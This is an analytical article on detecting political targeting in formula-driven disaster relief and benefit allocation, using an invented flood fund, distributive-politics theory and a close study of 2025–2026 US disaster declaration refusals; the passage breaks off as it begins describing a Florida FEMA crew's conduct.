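# Detecting political targeting when automated systems allocate disaster relief and public benefits

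## How an automated allocation can be steered, and what counts as evidence

Political targeting is giving or withholding public help, or choosing whom to inspect, because of how people or places vote. It is part of distributive politics, the study of how governments divide money, jobs, roads and services among places and groups. *Distributive Politics Around the World* (Golden and Min, 2013) reviews more than 150 studies from over three dozen countries outside the United States. Most of these studies are based on the assumption that politicians want to stay in office and distribute benefits to that end.

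Governments now use software to allocate much of their disaster relief and public benefits. A ministry collects data on households or towns, a formula or trained model turns the data into a score, a threshold or ranking determines who qualifies, and an official signs the result. The allocation system is this whole chain, including the official. Automation makes political targeting harder to establish. Targeting is recognisable when a minister sends a cheque to a loyal mayor, but a minister who picks the formula can point out that it does not include party affiliation, and few outsiders can see enough of the chain to challenge this defence.

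### One relief fund, stage by stage

In an invented case, a river floods, 10,000 households apply for help, and the government has money for 4,000 equal grants. Half of the applicants live upstream in farming towns, own their houses and mostly vote for the incumbent party. The other half rent flats in the port and mostly vote for the opposition. No one enters a party name into the system that allocates the grants.

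Somebody has to decide what the fund is for before any software runs. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviews 75 papers on systems for sharing out scarce help, most of them in healthcare. Some designers aimed to help the most vulnerable people, some those with the best prospects after help, and some those who would gain most from it. Researchers considered ethical questions when choosing the goal in only about a third of the papers. These goals can favour different people. Suppose three flooded households are rated on a recovery scale from 0 to 100, and a grant would raise a port tenant from 20 to 45, a shopkeeper from 40 to 75, and a farmer with savings from 60 to 90. The tenant is the most vulnerable, the farmer ends up best off and the shopkeeper gains most. A minister could publicly defend any of the three goals,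 but the choice already moves money between upstream and the port.

Next, the fund requires a need measure, the quantity that should drive the allocation, which here is flood damage. If inspectors start upstream and run out of time before they reach the port, their file will contain little recorded damage for port homes. An application form that asks for a land register number has the same effect, because tenants do not have one. Tenancy then becomes a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, and in this province it is a fairly good proxy for party.

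The next step is setting the weights. Suppose the score combines damage to the building with lost income, each out of 100. An upstream household has 80 for the building and 40 for income, and a port household has 40 and 80. With equal weights, both score 60. If the weights change to 60% for the building and 40% for income, the upstream household scores 64 and the port household scores 56. If the cutoff is 60, this small, seemingly technical change decides who gets the grant. A formula can carry a political bias even when the ministry applies it to everyone alike, as a study by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) found for Ghana's district grants.

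The system then has to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common designs. Under a strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the neediest category, then everyone in the next, until the money runs out partway through a category. Moon and Guha call this the cutoff category and assume that everyone in it has the same chance of being served. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed share of the budget.

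Suppose the flood did hit upstream harder. Of 2,000 households with severe damage, 1,400 are upstream; 3,000 with serious damage are split evenly; and of 5,000 with moderate damage, 2,100 are upstream. With 4,000 grants, a ranking serves all the severe cases and two thirds of the serious ones, so 48% of upstream applicants and 32% of port applicants get a grant, a ratio of 1.5. If the minister instead pays 2,000 grants of double the size, only severe cases get anything, the rates fall to 28% and 12%, and the ratio rises to 2.3. If the three bands had received weighted shares of 50%, 30% and 20% of the grants, the ratio would have been 1.4 at either number of grants. In every case, households in the same band have the same chance of a grant wherever they live. Moon and Guha show that under a ranking the ratio between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. An incumbent whose supporters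 are concentrated at the top of the list can therefore favour them over other applicants by paying fewer, larger grants.

An official who fills in the forms and knows the cutoff can also adjust answers until a favoured household just qualifies. If this happens often enough, an unnatural number of cases will fall just on the qualifying side of the cutoff, and analysts can check for this with a density test.

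An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation of a score, formula or agency. Some overrides are necessary because no form can cover every case. But a minister who grants appeals from upstream and leaves those from the port unanswered changes the result without changing the software. Officials can also easily favor one group within the cutoff category, because outside Moon and Guha's model nothing requires them to choose recipients by lottery.

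An allocation can also be steered through the timing of payments. If the fund pays upstream in the month before an election and the port in the month after, the annual accounts will look normal. Researchers call spending that follows the electoral calendar the political business cycle, and Golden and Min report that the national-level evidence for it is stronger and more consistent in less developed countries.

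### Whom would an incumbent favour?

All of this assumes that the incumbent wants to help upstream. The theory of distributive politics supports that assumption much less firmly than common sense does.

The common-sense version is the core-voter model, from Cox and McCubbins (1986). In this model, politicians dislike risk, and voters respond more strongly to benefits from a party they already like. The safest way for an incumbent party to win votes with public money is therefore to spend in its core areas, where it has strong support. For the relief fund, that means the most loyal upstream towns.

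A year later Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, arrived at nearly the reverse. In their model two parties promise transfers to groups of voters. Each voter weighs the money against everything else he or she likes or dislikes about the parties, and the parties know these other feelings only as probabilities. When neither party can gain by changing its promise, both make the same one. If the members of each group are alike, that promise satisfies

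v′(c) × f(0) = λ

where v′(c) is the value of a little more money to someone with income c, f(0) measures how many of the group's members sit on the fence when the two offers match, and λ is the same for every group. In words, a party keeps moving money towards a group until the next coin buys no more votes there than anywhere else.

Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility, so that v′(c) = 1/c, and party preferences follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Lindbeck and Weibull show that an equilibrium exists under these assumptions. In this case f(0) equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a member votes for a given party when the offers match, and income after transfers is proportional to f(0). This value is 0.25 for a group that splits 50–50 and 0.09 for one that leans 90–10. Members of the divided group therefore end up with about 2.8 times as much income, whichever way the other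 group leans. Both parties favor swing voters over their own loyalists.

Modest changes to the model can overturn this result. When Lindbeck and Weibull let people abstain if the parties seem much the same, the favoured groups became those on the edge between voting and not voting, who can be moderately partisan on either side. They also modelled parties that maximise their chance of winning instead of their number of votes. If one party is more popular, both parties then tilt the money towards that party's partisans. This happens because a single vote matters only if all the others tie. Without one supporter of the popular party, the remaining electorate is slightly closer to a tie, so that supporter's vote is slightly more likely to decide the election.

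Dixit and Londregan (1996), in *The determinants of success of special interests in redistributive politics*, combined the two traditions in one model and found that whom parties target depends on how well they can deliver benefits to each group. If both parties can deliver equally well to any group, both court swing voters. If each party delivers better to its own supporters, each can end up favoring its core supporters. Golden and Min explain that a party worker who knows which supporter has just lost a job or a house can help that person with almost no waste, whereas money for unfamiliar voters in the middle goes partly to people who will not switch their vote.

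Even surveys of individual voters have not settled whether parties direct benefits to loyal supporters or to voters they need to persuade. Susan Stokes surveyed nearly 2,000 voters in three Argentine provinces and found that the Peronist party's handouts did not go to its most loyal supporters. Simeon Nichter reanalysed the same survey and argued that it fitted better with the party using handouts to get its own supporters to vote. Most studies have only district-level data, which adds another ambiguity because money for a closely divided district may go to the loyalists inside it. Golden and Min quote an example from the 2004 US presidential campaign, when Republicans targeted the swing state of Ohio but by all accounts put more effort there into mobilising their base than into persuading undecided voters.

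Incumbents also have a motive to favor aligned areas, meaning those their own party governs. In *Tying Your Enemy's Hands in Close Races*, Brollo and Nannicini (2012) modeled a president who sends money to towns where voters give the mayor part of the credit. The president therefore wants to help allied mayors win re-election and avoid funding opponents' campaigns. The effect should be largest where the last mayoral race was close, because money can change the next result there. In Brazil, they found that towns whose mayor belonged to the president's coalition received about one third more in discretionary infrastructure transfers during the two years before the next municipal election. Most of the gap came from cuts to opposition mayors who had won narrowly. The model also predicted extra money for allies who had won narrowly, but allied strongholds received more.

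Bremer and Hetzel (2025), in *Political alignment and the distribution of investment subsidies*, studied all German districts from 1995 to 2018 and found that party favouritism influenced state government subsidies but not federal ones.

Under these theories, a town that the opposition narrowly won should get more money if voters credit the national government for it, because many of them are persuadable, and less if they credit the mayor. Both patterns exist. Ward and John, whose work Golden and Min summarise, found larger central grants for English marginal constituencies that the opposition held, while Brazil's presidents gave less to the equivalent towns. Larcinese, Snyder and Testa studied federal spending across the American states from 1978 to 2002 and found no advantage for swing or battleground states, nor any sign that vote-seeking distorted the distribution. But in 2006 Larcinese,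 Rizzo and Testa reported that states that heavily supported the president received more. According to *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (2013), loyal voters in a range of developing democracies receive more, and swing voters less, than the swing theory predicts.

In the relief fund, extra money upstream fits the core model, extra money for the divided suburbs fits the swing model, and a shortfall in one port district fits alignment. An analyst who looks for a theory after seeing the finished list will nearly always find one. The pattern has some value as evidence only if the analyst can say beforehand, from how the country's elections work and how its politicians claim credit, which places the incumbent had reason to favour.

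### Outcome, need and intent

People who accuse a government of targeting usually make one of three claims, and often switch between them. The weakest is that outcomes differ by party. A stronger claim is that outcomes still differ after accounting for need. The strongest is that someone intended the difference. Each stronger claim requires additional evidence.

The table shows two versions of the relief fund. Fund A uses the ranking from above, with the flood worse upstream. In Fund B, the flood hit both places equally.

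| Damage | Fund A, upstream | Fund A, port | Fund B, upstream | Fund B, port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,400 of 1,400 | 600 of 600 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Serious | 1,000 of 1,500 | 1,000 of 1,500 | 1,400 of 1,500 | 600 of 1,500 |
| Moderate | 0 of 2,100 | 0 of 2,900 | 0 of 2,500 | 0 of 2,500 |
| All grants | 2,400 of 5,000 (48%) | 1,600 of 5,000 (32%) | 2,400 of 5,000 (48%) | 1,600 of 5,000 (32%) |

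Both funds have the same 16-percentage-point gap in the bottom row. In Fund A, the gap disappears when we compare households with equal damage. In Fund B, it remains, but only in the serious band, where 93% of upstream applicants succeeded, compared with 40% of port applicants.

Regression with controls makes this comparison for many variables at once. It estimates the gap between two groups among cases that match on the other recorded characteristics. With the damage band as the control, it would return a gap of zero for Fund A and 16 points for Fund B. But it can adjust only for what somebody recorded, and it assumes the records are accurate. If inspectors had recorded several hundred moderately damaged upstream homes as severe, Fund A's table would still show no gap. The steering would be in the damage ratings that the analyst used to define need, so controlling for those ratings would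 hide it. This is why Golden and Min call for a baseline, an independent idea of what a good allocation would have been, before anyone measures departures from it.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places where something switched, such as towns that elected a mayor from the incumbent's party, with the change over the same years in places where nothing switched. This cancels out fixed differences between the towns. Brollo and Nannicini give an example of how the method can mislead. An economic crisis might push export regions towards one party, which might then send them money because it believes in helping exporters. The vote and the money would move together without any tactical motive.

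Their own method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, where the side a case falls on is nearly random. They compared towns where the president's ally barely won with towns where the ally barely lost. This removes most rival explanations, provided that nobody can choose their side of the cutoff. They checked that condition for the elections with a density test, among others. The estimate applies only to close races, and in their model the effect there is an upper bound on the average effect across all towns.

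Any of these methods can find a gap that arose by chance. A gap is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and by convention "rarely" usually means less than one time in twenty. If a fair lottery awarded the 2,000 grants in the serious band, with 1,500 households on each side, it would produce a gap of more than about 3.4 points only one time in twenty, so Fund B's 53-point gap is not luck. With only 15 households on each side and 20 grants, the lottery would produce a gap of 27 points or more about one time in four. In a small programme, real targeting can therefore go undetected, and a chance gap can be mistaken for targeting.

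Testing a single programme may also mislead, because a government can withhold power lines from a group and compensate it with clinics. Posner and Kramon, in a study that Golden and Min discuss, compared five public goods in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia and found that the favoured ethnic group depended on the good. They found favouritism in household electricity in Zambia but not in Kenya, and in primary education in Malawi but not in Zambia.

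Fund B's gap would remain after the controls and be statistically significant, but it still might not be deliberate political targeting. Perhaps upstream town halls have experienced clerks who send in complete files, while the port's benefits office was flooded. Or the minister may have grown up on a farm and sincerely think that farmers come first. In *Pork Barrel Cycles*, Drazen and Eslava (2006) build their model around this last problem, with a voter who receives money just before an election and cannot tell whether it reflects manipulation or the incumbent's real preference for that kind of spending.

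To establish whether the gap was intended, an investigator has to find the stage of the chain that produced it. For Fund B that means the serious band, and the first thing to ask for is the list of overrides. If the score alone yields equal rates and the signed overrides account for the difference, the investigator can ask the officials who signed them why they did so. If the score itself produced the gap, the useful test is a replay, in which the investigator reruns the allocation on the same data with the weights that staff considered and rejected, to see who would have received what. Suppose the ministry tried six sets of weights and adopted the one that was best for upstream, with no reason on file. That would not prove intent, but it would be much harder to explain than 48 against 32, and only someone with access to the ministry's files could find it.

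## United States disaster declarations: presidents' decisions against damage thresholds

In the United States, the president makes the final decision on a state's request for federal disaster relief and can grant or refuse it for almost any reason. Before that, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) measures the damage and compares it with a published threshold. Anyone can compare the president's decision with the figure meant to guide it, so overrides are unusually easy to spot.

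### From the governor's request to the president's signature

Town and county officials first estimate the damage. If the state cannot cope, it asks FEMA for a joint preliminary damage assessment, in which federal and state staff determine what the disaster cost and which counties it hit. The governor, or the leader of a tribal nation, uses the findings to ask the president to declare a major disaster. After a catastrophe, the president can declare one immediately, without the assessment.

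A declaration can make three kinds of aid available. Public Assistance pays at least 75% of the cost of emergency work and of repairs to roads, bridges and public buildings. Individual Assistance gives households a few thousand dollars each for emergency expenses, and Hazard Mitigation pays for protection against future disasters.

FEMA uses a per-resident damage indicator for Public Assistance. The Revolving Door Project (2025), a watchdog group openly critical of the present administration, gives the current figure as $1.94. Massachusetts, with about 7 million people, needs roughly $13.6 million in eligible damage to meet it. A state that falls short may still get a declaration, because officials can weigh other factors. Household aid has no threshold, although FEMA calculates a ratio of damage to local wealth.

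FEMA then sends the White House a recommendation. Michael Coen, the agency's chief of staff under Democratic presidents, told Frank (2026), in *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding*, that the advice on Public Assistance followed the indicator "about 100 percent of the time". Under the Stafford Act, the 1988 law that governs federal relief, the decision is at the president's discretion, whatever FEMA recommends, and states cannot challenge it in court. The act also requires officials to give assistance in an "equitable and impartial manner", but CEPR, a Washington think tank, objects that it does not tell the president how to do so.

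### What researchers had found before 2025

Economists and political scientists suspected presidents of steering declarations long before the present dispute. In *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel (2003) compared states during the 1990s and found more declarations in states that mattered to the president electorally, and more money in states whose members of Congress sat on FEMA's oversight committees. They attributed nearly half of all relief to politics. In *Political Disaster*, Andrew Reeves (2011) studied 1981 to 2004 and found that after the Stafford Act a highly competitive state could expect about twice as many declarations as an uncompetitive one.

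Comparing states can make it hard to separate the influence of politics from that of disaster damage. Florida, for example, was for years both an electoral battleground and often hit by hurricanes, so researchers have to trust the damage records to tell the two influences apart.

*Disastrous Discretion* (Schneider and Kunze, 2025) examines every hurricane strike from 1965 to 2018. It combines the chance timing and location of the storms, which do not depend on how people vote, with changes in political alignment. An area governed by the president's party in one decade may be governed by the opposition in the next, so storms hit the same places under friendly and unfriendly presidents.

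The working paper *Disastrous Discretion* (2021) found no political bias in disaster declarations after very strong or very weak hurricanes. After medium-strength ones, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many declarations. This pattern accounted for 8.3% of relief spending, about $400 million a year. The paper suggests that bias is too politically damaging when it is obvious whether relief is needed.

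An analyst who pools storms of all strengths can miss targeting. In the 2021 version, the bias after medium storms was up to eight times the average estimate. If, for example, one storm in eight is of medium strength, and friendly areas have a 40-point advantage after those storms and none after the rest, the average advantage is only 5 points. A researcher with a few hundred storms could easily attribute that to chance.

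Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, looked one stage earlier, at the damage assessment. FEMA has published these assessments since 2008, and each lists the counties that officials judged to need help. To measure flooding independently of officials' judgments, Farkas and Kim used a hydrological model that estimates the daily flow of every river from rainfall, soil and terrain. They counted a neighbourhood as flooded if the flow reached a level expected about once every year and a half, then added up the value of the homes in the flooded neighbourhoods. Their measure of flood intensity, F, is the logarithm of that sum.

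Their sample was 133 flood disasters. Within each one they compared counties in the same state, after allowing for each county's usual chance of being on the list. One extra point of vote margin for the sitting president changed a county's chance of inclusion by

0.72 − 0.03 × F percentage points.

For an average flood, F is 20.7, and each point of margin changes a county's chance of making the list by about 0.1 percentage points. Margins have a standard deviation of 39.5 points across counties, so a county one standard deviation less friendly to the president was about 4 percentage points less likely to make the list. Only 22% of counties made it. The effect shrinks as F grows and, with these rounded coefficients, reaches zero at an F of about 24, two standard deviations above the average flood.

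The February 2019 floods in Tennessee illustrate the pattern, though a single case is weak evidence. The model estimated similar flood intensity around the state's four big cities. The assessment included the counties containing Knoxville and Chattanooga, which had mostly voted for President Donald Trump, but not those containing Memphis and Nashville, which had mostly voted against him.

Farkas and Kim suspect that officials anticipate what the president would like. The bias was significantly smaller where a career civil servant held an executive post in the FEMA regional office, but having a political appointee there made no such difference. Support for the state's governor had no effect, and neither did the president's party or whether the county was a battleground. The lack of a battleground effect fits poorly with Reeves's result. The study includes only disasters that a president went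 on to declare, so it provides no evidence about refusals, which is a large gap.

If assessors tend to leave out counties that voted against the president, FEMA's damage totals will be too low for states with many such counties. Comparing a president's decisions with the damage threshold would then understate any bias against those states.

### Counting approvals in 2025 and 2026

Refusals became the main issue in Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. Frank, a reporter for Politico's E&E News, reviewed 2,500 natural disaster declarations since 1981. In the first 14 months of the term, Trump approved 23% of requests from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, and 89% from states where Republicans held all three posts. Democratic-led states also waited longer for an answer, an average of 80 days compared with 39 for Republican-led states.

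The Associated Press did its own count in July and found a much smaller gap between governors of the two parties (ABC News, *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid, denying Democratic states more*, 2026). The Urban Institute, a research group, grouped requests by the state's vote in the 2024 presidential election, and Senator Whitehouse's office (2026) quotes its result.

| Count | How it groups states | Republican side approved | Democratic side approved |
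|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, March 2026 | Governor and both senators | 89% | 23% |
| Associated Press, July 2026 | Governor | 80% | About 60% |
| Associated Press, July 2026 | 2024 presidential vote | More than 75% | Less than 50% |
| Urban Institute, by July 2026 | 2024 presidential vote | About 84% | 42% |

The gap is 66 points in the first row and about 20 in the second, and both can be correct because the rows classify states differently. Kansas and Kentucky each have a Democratic governor and two Republican senators, and both voted for Trump. Frank's rule puts them in neither group, the governor rule counts them as Democratic, and the vote rule puts them on Trump's side. The Revolving Door Project lists nine approvals for these two states by mid-July 2026, all of which raise the Democratic rate under the governor rule. The refusal of Vermont's request lowers the Republican rate under that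 rule, because Vermont has a Republican governor even though it voted heavily against Trump.

Grouping states by governor mixes hostile states with friendly ones whose governor is from the other party. Frank's grouping removes these mixed cases, which sharpens the contrast but leaves fewer requests to compare. Frank reports ten denials and a 23% approval rate for Democratic-led states, which means three approvals in 13 decisions. Sorting the Revolving Door Project's entries by Frank's rule gives the same 3 of 13, and 24 of 27 for Republican-led states. If each Democratic-led request had also had an 89% chance of approval, the probability of three or fewer approvals would be less than one in ten million. Trump decides requests in batches, so they are not really independent and that figure should not be taken literally, but luck is not a plausible explanation.

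The 23% is also out of date. The disparity narrowed from April to October 2026 but remained. For those months, the same list and rule give roughly 9 approvals in 16 decisions for Democratic-led states (56%) and 26 in 30 for Republican-led ones (87%), excluding appeals against earlier refusals. Random allocation of approvals would produce a gap that wide about one time in thirty. The old figure continued to circulate without its original definition. Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *Gov. Sherrill, White House spar over denial of disaster relief*, cites a July memo by House Democrats for a 23% approval rate among Democratic governors, which is not what Frank had counted.

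Approval rates under earlier administrations give some idea of the size of an ordinary gap. Every earlier administration since Ronald Reagan's approved at least 67% of requests from Democratic-led states. In his first term, Trump approved 93% of requests from Democratic-led states and 89% from Republican-led ones. In his second term, Barack Obama approved 87% of requests from Democratic governors and 79% from Republican governors. His approval rate was the same for states that had voted for him and states that had voted against him, so an 8-point gap can disappear when states are grouped differently. Trump's second-term gap appears under all three groupings.

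The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites literature that describes disaster relief as politicised no matter who is in charge, with examples going back to the New Deal. The hurricane study partly supports this, but it found bias only for storms where reasonable officials could disagree about the need.

### Requests above the threshold

Approval rates do not account for need, and Democratic-led states might have asked more often for aid they did not qualify for. Comparing presidents' decisions with the damage threshold accounts for need using the government's own measure instead of statistical controls.

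FEMA's records back to 2007 show that every president from George W. Bush to Joe Biden approved every Public Assistance request above the damage threshold. Trump broke this pattern on 11 April 2025, when he denied Washington state's request for help after storms in November 2024. FEMA had documented $34 million in damage there, against a threshold of $14.5 million. By March 2026 Trump had denied nine requests above the threshold. Six came from states where Democrats held the governorship and both Senate seats, two from states with mixed leadership, and one from Nebraska, where Republicans held all three.

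Democratic-led states had six qualifying requests refused, and Republican-led states had one. It is very unlikely that Democratic-led states had more refusals simply because they filed six times as many qualifying requests. Frank does not give the number of qualifying requests from each side, but Republican-led states had about twice as many requests decided overall in that period.

Trump also refused household aid to Illinois after two storms in the summer of 2025, for which FEMA had documented $46 million and $83 million in damage to homes. Household aid has no damage threshold, so these refusals have to be compared with past decisions. According to the Revolving Door Project, since 2019 presidents had approved every request with a damage-to-wealth ratio above 12.5. The ratios for the Illinois storms were 39 and 71.

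Frank contrasts Trump's approval of aid for Oklahoma, a Republican-led state whose damage exceeded the threshold by less than $40,000, with his refusals of Democratic requests that far exceeded their thresholds. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Trump approved Oklahoma's request on 18 March 2025, more than three weeks before he first refused a qualifying request. The difference could therefore reflect a policy change in April that applied to every state.

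The decisions of summer 2026 avoid this problem because they fell within days of each other. On 30 June Trump approved 11 requests, five of them from states with Republican governors. On 2 July he refused requests from four Democratic-led states for $227 million after a February snowstorm. *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states* (Frank, 2026) compares FEMA's figures for the approved and refused requests. In the table, the thresholds for New York and Rhode Island are $1.94 multiplied by population.

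| State | Damage | Threshold | Damage as a multiple of threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | $19 million | About $2 million | About 9 | Refused |
| New Jersey | $84.4 million | About $18.5 million | 4.6 | Refused |
| Massachusetts | $45 million | $13.6 million | 3.3 | Refused |
| New York | $79 million | About $39 million | 2 | Refused |
| Louisiana (tropical storm) | $8.6 million | About the same | About 1 | Approved |

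The other states whose requests Trump approved that week also had damage close to their thresholds. Three of them, Kansas, Michigan and Wisconsin, had Democratic governors, so he was not refusing every Democratic governor.

All four states appealed, and Trump rejected all four appeals on 1 September. The rejections add almost nothing to the evidence, because by August he had already rejected 15 other appeals in this term and reversed two refusals, and earlier presidents also rejected most appeals (Frank, 2026, *Democratic governors appeal Trump's denial of disaster aid*).

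### Thrift, snow and the ability to pay

MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, interprets the refusals as a decision to declare fewer disasters. Such a policy does exist. By the Associated Press count, Trump has refused a larger share of requests than any president since 1989, and the Revolving Door Project's list includes refusals for Republican governors in Tennessee, Oklahoma, Nebraska, Georgia, Idaho and West Virginia. At the end of October 2026, the list contained 19 requests from Democratic governors, nine from Republican governors and five from tribal governments.

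But thrift explains how many requests fail, and the dispute is about which ones. A president who wants to spend less can require more damage relative to the threshold, and the weakest requests then fail first. A president applying any single higher standard would not have denied Rhode Island, whose damage was nine times its threshold, and approved Louisiana, whose damage was about equal to its threshold.

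The best innocent explanation for the July decisions is a separate rule for snow. FEMA told Frank that damage from a snowstorm must be "genuinely extraordinary" and that East Coast states should generally manage such storms themselves. Senator Markey's office (2026) reports, in a letter asking Trump to reconsider, that FEMA gave Massachusetts a more specific reason for refusing its request, which was that the agency no longer counts the cost of clearing snow towards the threshold. If most of the state's $45 million went on ploughs and overtime, the eligible damage could fall below the $13.6 million threshold.

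The rule would break sharply with past practice. Rhode Island received federal relief after snowstorms in 2013, 2015 and 2022, all with much less snow, according to the governor's office's *Governor McKee Slams Trump Administration for Denying Rhode Island's Appeal* (2026). Congress had also specified in a January 2026 spending law that snowstorms remain eligible. Still, even a harsh or unlawful rule can be neutral between parties if FEMA applies it to everyone.

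Other winter storms of 2026 allow a rough check. Trump approved aid after winter storms for Mississippi, South Carolina and Kentucky but refused it to Georgia, whose governor is a Republican. He also approved aid to Delaware, a Democratic-led state, for a storm in late February, around the time of the blizzard further north. Two days before refusing Massachusetts, he approved a request over a winter storm and snowstorm from the Mashpee Wampanoag, a tribe whose land lies in that state. These decisions are too mixed to fit a simple rule against snow, and the Delaware approval does not fit a simple rule against Democrats. Some of these storms may have brought ice and broken power lines, while the blizzard mainly brought snow to clear. One test would be to remove snow clearance from each winter storm's damage assessment and see which states still meet their thresholds. If all four northeastern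 states fell below their thresholds and every approved state stayed above, a rule excluding snow clearance would explain the July decisions. Nobody outside the government has published such a test.

The White House's broader defence is that Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than any earlier administration did and has stopped "rubber stamping" FEMA's recommendations. A more thorough review should produce detailed reasons, but the administration's refusals mostly state only that aid "is not warranted". Thoroughness also doesn't explain why reviews take twice as long for Democratic-led states.

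In September a White House spokeswoman explained one refusal, telling Nieto-Munoz that New Jersey had the "fiscal and operational means" to deal with the storm itself. This reason has some basis in the law, which defines a major disaster as one beyond the capabilities of state and local governments. Refusing aid to richer states would also produce a partisan gap without any partisan motive, because many of the richest states vote Democratic. A state's wealth would then serve as a proxy for its politics, much as tenancy did in the invented flood fund. But FEMA has published no measure of fiscal capacity with a cutoff, so states cannot know in advance whether they are too rich to qualify, and outsiders cannot check whether officials applied the same standard to Texas.

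Frank also found that the refusals for Democratic-led states overwhelmingly hit counties that had voted for Trump in 2024, which he takes to mean that Trump was targeting state leaders who oppose him. On that reading, the refusals hurt Trump's own voters, the reverse of what the core-voter model predicts. This is closer to the model that Brollo and Nannicini applied to Brazil, in which a president withholds money from opponents who could take credit for it. However, most American counties vote Republican. In the flood study's sample, the average county gave Republican presidential candidates 62% of its vote, so a president who ignored politics would also have refused mostly Republican counties. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that Trump set out to punish Democratic voters, but much weaker evidence that he set out to punish Democratic governors.

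Trump's own statements are more direct evidence of motive. When he approved $25 million for Alaska in October 2025, he wrote on his social network that he had won the state "BIG in 2016, 2020, and 2024". He refused Illinois, Vermont and Maryland the same day. When he announced aid for Kansas, he thanked its Republican members of Congress but not the Democratic governor who had asked for it. Politicians of every party claim credit for relief, and a boast about an approval does not establish why he refused other states. Still, the posts fit the numbers. Kansas has done well under Trump despite its governor, and Republicans received the public credit.

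The evidence strongly supports the accusers' first two claims, that outcomes differ by party and that they still differ among requests that met the damage threshold by FEMA's own figures. The evidence of partisan intent is strong for the term as a whole but weaker for any single decision, especially the four snow refusals, which a bad rule could also explain.

### Who can check the decisions

The executive branch holds the documents that would settle the question. In June 2026 Democratic senators asked the White House budget office for every recommendation from FEMA's regional offices, headquarters and administrator, any White House analysis of that advice, and any new criteria, in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). With those documents, an investigator could find the stage at which each request failed. If regional staff recommended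 approval for both New Jersey and Louisiana, and officials above them changed only the New Jersey recommendation, the investigator would have few people to question.

On 30 October 2026 FEMA stopped including the list of pending disaster requests in its daily operations briefing, where it had appeared since at least 2012, which left outsiders with less information about those requests. *Trump administration stops disclosing disaster aid requests* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by Inland News Today, quotes FEMA as saying the change keeps the briefing focused on monitoring incidents and supporting operations. Coen called the briefing "the definitive tracker" of state requests.

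Approval rates are harder to calculate without the list, which was the only place that recorded requests as they came in. The list also recorded waiting times, which matter because a president who dislikes a request can leave it unanswered. Such a request never appears among the refusals. Fourteen weather-related requests were pending when the Revolving Door Project last updated its list, the day before the change. Governors sometimes announce their requests, but tribes and territories rarely do, so the record will now be least complete for the applicants with the smallest budgets.

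### Proposals to bind the president

On 7 October Trump denied Illinois aid for an August storm. Governor JB Pritzker appealed in early November, citing $43 million in damage, and said Congress should make sure FEMA does not base its decisions on a state's political leanings (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker appeals FEMA's decision to deny Illinois disaster aid*).

A bill already before Congress, S. 373, the Stopping Political Discrimination in Disaster Assistance Act, would add "political affiliation" to the grounds on which the government may not discriminate when it gives disaster aid, which include race, religion, nationality and economic status. Its sponsor, James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, first introduced it after a FEMA supervisor in 2024 told workers in Florida to skip homes with Trump signs. Several Democrats have joined him because of the refusals since then. Picon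 (2026), in *Congress wants to depoliticize disaster aid. Politics may stand in the way*, reported in August that supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which would spare Republicans a separate vote that might look like a rebuke to Trump.

Emergency managers expect little from the bill. Bryan Koon, who runs a consulting firm in the field, told Picon that adding two words would not take the politics out of disaster aid and that the system has to change. Andy Winkler of the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks the bill could help individual households but leaves the president's power over declarations untouched. The bill also has no enforcement mechanism. A worker who skips a house because of a sign breaks a clear rule, and a colleague can report it, but a president who refuses a state can cite snow, thrift or the state's wealth, and the law does not require him to give a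 reason.

Two Democratic senators from Rhode Island, Jack Reed and Sheldon Whitehouse, have proposed a bill, S. 5018, that would automatically approve every eligible request for the rest of Trump's term. The president could no longer deny eligible requests, but FEMA's damage assessment would become decisive, and Farkas and Kim found officials already leaning in the president's favor at that stage.

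The FEMA Review Council, a panel that Trump appointed, suggested a higher damage threshold in a May 2026 report. If the threshold had been twice as high in July, Rhode Island, New Jersey and Massachusetts would still have qualified on FEMA's original figures, New York would have been on the borderline, and Louisiana would have fallen short. A higher threshold would therefore save money, but presidents could still refuse requests that exceeded it.

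The reform debate also includes a proposal to release aid automatically when a gauge or model shows that a physical measurement, such as wind speed or flood depth, has passed a set value. Insurers call this a parametric payment. It would require neither a damage survey nor a request that can wait months for a decision. The flood study gives some idea of whether this could work, since its hydrological model came within 5% to 20% of the readings at river stations. Officials would have much less room to adjust a river-flow figure than a list of damaged counties. They would still have to choose the trigger value and the hazards it covers, and that choice could favour one region over another for years. A trigger that used only wind speed and flood depth would release no money for snow, so it would not have helped the four northeastern states.

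## Homes skipped by United States disaster workers, 2021 to 2024

After a president declares a disaster, survivors still have to apply for household aid, and until 2025 FEMA sent crews door to door to help them. These workers chose which doors to knock on, and their notes became FEMA's record of each street, though they had no say over formulas or thresholds. In October 2024, a crew leader in Florida told her staff to avoid homes with Trump signs, which led to the bill S. 373.

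### Crew 33

Hurricane Milton struck Florida on 9 October 2024, less than two weeks after Hurricane Helene. The Office of Special Counsel's *Complaint for Disciplinary Action* (2025) describes what followed, with dates. The office enforces the Hatch Act, a 1939 law that restricts federal employees' political activity. Congress passed it partly because politicians had manipulated relief money.

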